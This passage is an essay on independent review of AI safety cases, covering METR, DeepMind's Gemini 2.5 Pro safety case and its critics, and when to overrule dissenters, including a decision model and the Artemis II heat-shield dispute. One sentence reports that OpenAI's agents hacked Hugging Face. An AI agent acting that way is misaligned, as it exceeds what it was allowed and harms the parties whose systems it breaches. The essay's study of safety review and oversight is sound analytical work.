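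Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that less depends on the reviewer's character. Other scientists can then use the evidence and methods to form their own view. When investigators publish only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether they investigated well, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra admits that disclosure will never be complete. For example, METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts METR had used.

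This is a good answer to Gyges when the evidence can be public. Cotra gave it in September, six weeks before the November assessment. But that assessment was heavily redacted, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's social ties and dependence on access mattered more.

A second reviewer with the same private access would help. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. If two of them assessed the same confidential evidence separately and disagreed, the public would learn something without seeing the evidence. Ideally, someone other than Anthropic would choose the reviewers.

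### Opponents have biases too

The DeepMind reviewers hoped that trying to show the system unsafe would counter the authors' bias. The experiments on mock lawsuits suggest that it also biased the reviewers. They cited Knight Capital although its losses were below their threshold. They also criticised DeepMind for departing from a particular notation for safety cases. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method they were applying. Some of the faults they found are better evidence of whether the document fits that method than of whether the model was safe.

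The reviewers also applied a severe standard. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case, but DeepMind's safety framework described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had informed any decision to release the model or was only research, so they judged it as if it had supported a release. If it hadn't, some of what they called gaps was work the authors had never set out to do.

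DeepMind clarified the top claim for the reviewers beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers fairly describe their paper as one round in what could be a longer exchange. The author is usually best able to notice when an opponent leaves out reassuring results. An executive should see the authors' reply next to the criticism and find out which objections the opponents withdrew.

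### How long a review takes

DeepMind limited its safety case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months. It published the case in May 2025, and the review is dated April 2026, after the period the case covered had ended. The review could improve the next safety case, but it came too late to influence how DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro during those four months.

The review took three months, but its six outside reviewers each worked only one day a week. Over 13 weeks that came to 78 days of work, which the same six could in principle do in 13 working days if they worked full-time. In practice it would take longer, because reviewers need time to read and the developer needs time to answer, but three or four weeks seems plausible. The total is about four months of one person's labour, which is cheap for a company that can afford to train such a model. Finding experienced reviewers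 is probably harder than paying them, and for some of the six this was their first work on a safety case.

A shorter review might also find a lot. After the first independent reading, the team's combined notes already contained many of the concerns it later developed in detail, and the more experienced members had spotted more of them. A company in a hurry could ask several experts to read the case separately for two days each, then spend the remaining time on whatever worried them most. The reviewers say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further.

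Starting the review earlier would help more than doing it faster. An opponent who reads the test plan can point out, while there is still time to write different tests, that nine of the eleven measure the same thing.

### Will criticism discourage publication?

The outsiders could review DeepMind's case only because DeepMind had published it. A company that publishes a detailed argument may get 20 objections that it would have avoided by publishing nothing. The reviewers recognised that their criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases, and tried to reduce that risk by being constructive and by describing the gaps as typical of the field.

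Companies might also keep publishing but say less. The reviewers could attack the claim about human oversight because DeepMind had put it in its own box with a label for the evidence. A sentence such as "we believe our oversight is adequate" would have given them much less to criticize. Cotra complains that what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is already too general for anyone to verify or disprove.

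Polite criticism alone probably won't stop developers from gaining by keeping their arguments vague. Regulators or customers could remove that advantage by requiring every large developer to publish an argument at a similar level of detail. Until then, journalists and rival companies could at least avoid treating the number of published objections as a measure of danger, because the developer with the most objections may just have explained itself best.

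## When is it right to overrule a dissenter?

An executive who waited until nobody objected would hardly ever release anything. Six outside reviewers raised 20 objections to DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro without showing that the model was dangerous. Similarly, Paul Sean Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, thought that even after NASA had dealt with the risks of a crewed flight, "half of our own community would probably scream" at the launch (Stahl, 2026, *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*).

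### If any objection could stop a release

A company could decide that any dissent blocks a release. Suppose 20 people review each release, and each of them mistakenly objects to 5% of the safe ones. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them objects to a safe release is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The company would hold back almost two-thirds of its safe releases.

A veto might also change what people object to. Someone who wants a bigger team or a different design could threaten to use it, while someone with a slight doubt might keep quiet to avoid stopping a launch. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that without a veto somebody objects 60% of the time if it is unsafe and 20% of the time if it is safe. An objection then raises the chance that it is unsafe to 25%. If bargaining increases those rates to 70% and 50%, an objection raises that chance to only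 13%. This is a guess about incentives, and the ten or so dissents filed each year at the NRC don't help test it, because a dissent there doesn't give its author a veto.

### Why an objection that is probably wrong can justify delay

Let *p* be the chance that the objection is right, meaning that releasing the system now would cause the harm the dissenter fears. Call the cost of that harm *H* and the cost of delay *C*. Releasing now has an expected cost of *pH*. Delaying costs *C* whether or not the objection is right, and nothing more if the delay always prevents the harm. Delay is therefore the better choice when *C* is less than *pH*, or

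p > C/H.

If an unsafe release would do 50 times as much harm as a delay, the company should wait whenever an objection has more than a 2% chance of being right. An objection with a 5% chance is therefore enough reason to wait, even though the company will usually find that the dissenter was mistaken.

Delay rarely catches every real fault, though. If it catches only a fraction *q* of them, it saves *qpH* on average, and the threshold for waiting rises to *C/(qH)*. If it catches a quarter, the threshold is 1/(0.25 × 50), or 8%, and the same objection no longer justifies waiting.

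| Choice | Cost if the objection is right (5%) | Cost if it is wrong (95%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Delay that always prevents the harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay that catches a quarter of real faults | 38.5 | 1 | 2.9 |

So it matters what people will do with the extra time. Two more weeks of the same tests may find very little, whereas a test aimed at the dissenter's specific worry could find a lot. It is often worth doing a quick check first. If a day's check costs 0.05 and catches a quarter of real faults, it is justified when the objection has at least a 0.4% chance of being right. The 2025 testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off would probably have met that threshold, whether or not it justified a longer delay.

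When one delay could deal with several objections, they should be weighed together, like minor doubts in a safety case. If three unrelated objections each have a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 3%, which is above the 2% threshold.

A company often bears most of the loss from a late launch, while strangers may suffer most of the harm from an unsafe one. If the company counts only a fifth of *H*, its threshold rises from 2% to 10%. Delay can also hurt outsiders, for example by keeping a useful medical system from patients, and *C* should include that harm.

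The least reliable number is *p*, because the person estimating it may also want to launch. An executive could choose the threshold before hearing the objection and ask someone with no stake in the launch to estimate *p*. This would make it harder to adjust both figures to justify the launch, though it wouldn't make the estimate accurate.

### The heat shield on Artemis II

NASA had to make this kind of choice before Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The Orion capsule from Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight, had returned in 2022 with a damaged heat shield. The shield's material, Avcoat, should char and wear away evenly, but chunks had broken off in more than 100 places. In May 2024 the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) listed the shield among the anomalies that posed significant risks to a crew.

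Engineers found that the Avcoat cracked under the pressure of gas trapped inside it, because the material was not permeable enough. About 6% of the Artemis I shield's surface was permeable, and that part didn't crack. NASA had already fitted the Artemis II shield before Artemis I flew, and Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that this second shield had no permeable areas.

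NASA (2024) announced in December that it would keep the shield and aim to launch in April 2026. It planned to bring Orion down more steeply so that the capsule would spend less time at the highest temperatures. Replacing the shield would have delayed the launch further. NASA also argued that changing how it made the Avcoat would introduce new uncertainties, so a new shield would not have removed all the risk.

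The engineers tried to allow for what they didn't know. According to Chang, in *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*, they assumed in their simulations that any block that got hot enough would crack and lose a whole layer, exposing the next to even faster heating. Enough of the shield survived in repeated runs. They also examined what would happen if an entire block was lost, and concluded that the carbon-fibre and titanium structure underneath would keep the cabin intact.

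### Camarda's objections

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist who had left NASA in 2019, thought the agency should not put a crew on the flight. He argued that NASA could not know the worst case without understanding how cracks grow. NASA's main software, the Crack Indication Tool, estimated when a crack would start but not how far it would spread. Camarda (2026) adds in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that engineers had calibrated the tool on flat samples four to six inches across, but the real shield is curved and 16.5 feet wide. He also doubted that the new path would help much, because 40–45% of the larger chunks lost on Artemis I had come off during the first burst of heating, before the part of the flight that NASA blamed.

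Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, reviewed NASA's investigation and conceded the point about crack growth. But he thought a full physical model was nearly impossible for this material. He was convinced because the tool had reproduced the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield and its predictions had matched laboratory tests.

Camarda's hunch was that the crew had a 95% chance of returning safely, so telling him that they would probably survive did not answer his objection. NASA needed reasons to think that the risk was far below 1 in 20, and it ran worst-case simulations to try to provide them. In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer, put the risk of the shield failing at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50.

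The purpose of a delay matters. Under the illustrative thresholds of 2% and 8%, Camarda's 5% would justify a delay that removed the danger but not one that removed only a quarter of it. Camarda wanted NASA to stand down and build a better analysis, but by his own account, the retired researcher who had developed such an analysis admitted that it could not predict when chunks would break off. A delay to fit a permeable shield looks easier to defend, because NASA had evidence that permeable Avcoat didn't crack and already planned to use it on later flights.

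### A hearing after the decision

NASA had sought outside criticism before it decided. Hill led an independent review team that met the engineers in April 2024, and he told Stahl he had expected to reject their plan. Olivas said the engineers welcomed his doubts. He also offered to hear from any employee who was afraid to speak up, but none came forward.

Isaacman, the new administrator, invited Olivas and Camarda to a meeting on 8 January 2026, 13 months after NASA had announced its decision. He said he wanted to gauge dissenting opinions. Olivas left with his remaining doubts resolved. Camarda says he was given one day to read hundreds of technical pages, that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final, and that he was not allowed to present his case.

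Stahl wrote that the two former astronauts "appeared to accept the decision" afterwards, but only one of them had, because Camarda told Chang shortly before the launch that NASA should not fly. Camarda may be biased, but he is a good witness to whether he changed his own mind. NASA officials later said that mission managers had agreed unanimously to launch, which could be true even if people who weren't mission managers strongly opposed it.

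Camarda also says NASA employees and contractors were afraid to contradict the programme in public. Dan Rasky, a heat-shield specialist who shared Camarda's objections, went on television only after retiring from NASA. If Camarda is right about the fear, the fact that no employee approached Olivas is weak evidence that none had doubts.

### Judging the decision by the landing

Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April. Both sides of the dispute over the re-entry plan had expected the crew to survive, so the safe return is weak evidence of who was right. Fortune (2026) nevertheless put its account of the plan and Camarda's warning under the heading "It paid off".

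Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the true risk was Camarda's 5% or a much lower 0.1%. A safe landing had a 95% chance on the first view and a 99.9% chance on the second. After the landing, the probability that Camarda was right should fall from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999) ≈ 49%.

About 46 safe flights in a row would shift the odds tenfold in favour of the lower figure. Camarda had worried that a safe flight would persuade NASA's leaders that their way of making decisions was sound. Olivas, who supported the launch, agreed that people sometimes mistake luck for skill.

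A disaster would have been much stronger evidence about the risk, because it was 50 times as likely on Camarda's figure. It would have raised the same person's probability that Camarda was right to 98%. But someone who started out 99% sure of the lower figure would still have been about 66% sure of it. Investigators who know the outcome also tend to forget that a decision to accept a risk of one in a thousand can be right and still end badly, since the people who made it could use only what they knew beforehand.

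The state of the shield is more informative than the survival of the crew. Before the landing, Howard Hu, Orion's programme manager, predicted in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that Orion might lose some char, but less than on Artemis I. Lausson (2026) reports in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* that in October NASA counted nine damaged places, against 103 on the earlier flight. If the new path had prevented only the later losses, Camarda's figures suggest that roughly 40 should have remained, though the estimate is rough because his percentages were for the larger chunks. The result is good evidence against his claim that a new path would do little, especially as the second shield was less permeable. It doesn't show that NASA could have predicted how a crack would spread if one had started.

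An earlier dispute about the same shield had a worse outcome. Orion's first test capsule, in 2014, held its Avcoat in a honeycomb, as the Apollo capsules had. Camarda says that engineers filed a dissent when NASA decided to switch to solid blocks, and that the programme's leaders dismissed it. The blocks later cracked. But NASA says the honeycomb version had also cracked during manufacture, was weaker than expected, and was probably unusable for a return from the Moon. So the leaders may have had good reasons to overrule the engineers, even though the blocks turned out to have a serious fault.

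### Signs of rejection and signs of suppression

Since outcomes are weak evidence of whether overruling a dissenter was right, it is better to look at how the organisation handled the objection. One useful sign is whether the dissenter agrees that the decision-maker stated the objection correctly. In the invented safety case, "the tester would like more time" is a poor summary of the view that two weeks was too short to elicit the model's full capabilities. The tester can accept a better summary and still be overruled. If a dissenter rejects every summary, the company can attach the objection in the dissenter's own words.

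The timing of a written answer also matters, because it can influence the decision only if it comes first, and anyone who writes one afterwards has a decision to defend. Hill's team had examined NASA's reasoning before December 2024. But according to Camarda, NASA redacted almost all of the team's final report, so outsiders can't tell how well it answered his point about crack growth.

Decision-makers should also be able to name a result that would have changed their minds, preferably before anyone runs the test. NASA met this standard fairly well in 2024, when it twice postponed the flight, partly to collect more data. But if Isaacman did declare the decision final at the start of the January meeting, nothing Camarda showed him there could have changed it.

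Finally, readers can check whether the objection appears in the final document. Camarda alleges that the review team's leader told members early on that they would all have to agree with the report and that it would contain no dissenting opinions. If so, the report's unanimity is weak evidence of what they thought.

NASA seems mostly to have rejected Camarda's objection rather than suppressed it. The objection reached the administrator, and engineers had done worst-case analysis that dealt with much of it. His complaint about a 2019 ground test is more troubling. He found a figure in the review team's report showing that Avcoat had cracked and shed material in that test, three years before Artemis I. He says the programme dismissed the result. When he raised it at the January meeting, NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, replied, "Hindsight is 20/20." That would be a fair reply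 if someone in 2019 had investigated the cracks and recorded a reason for discounting them.
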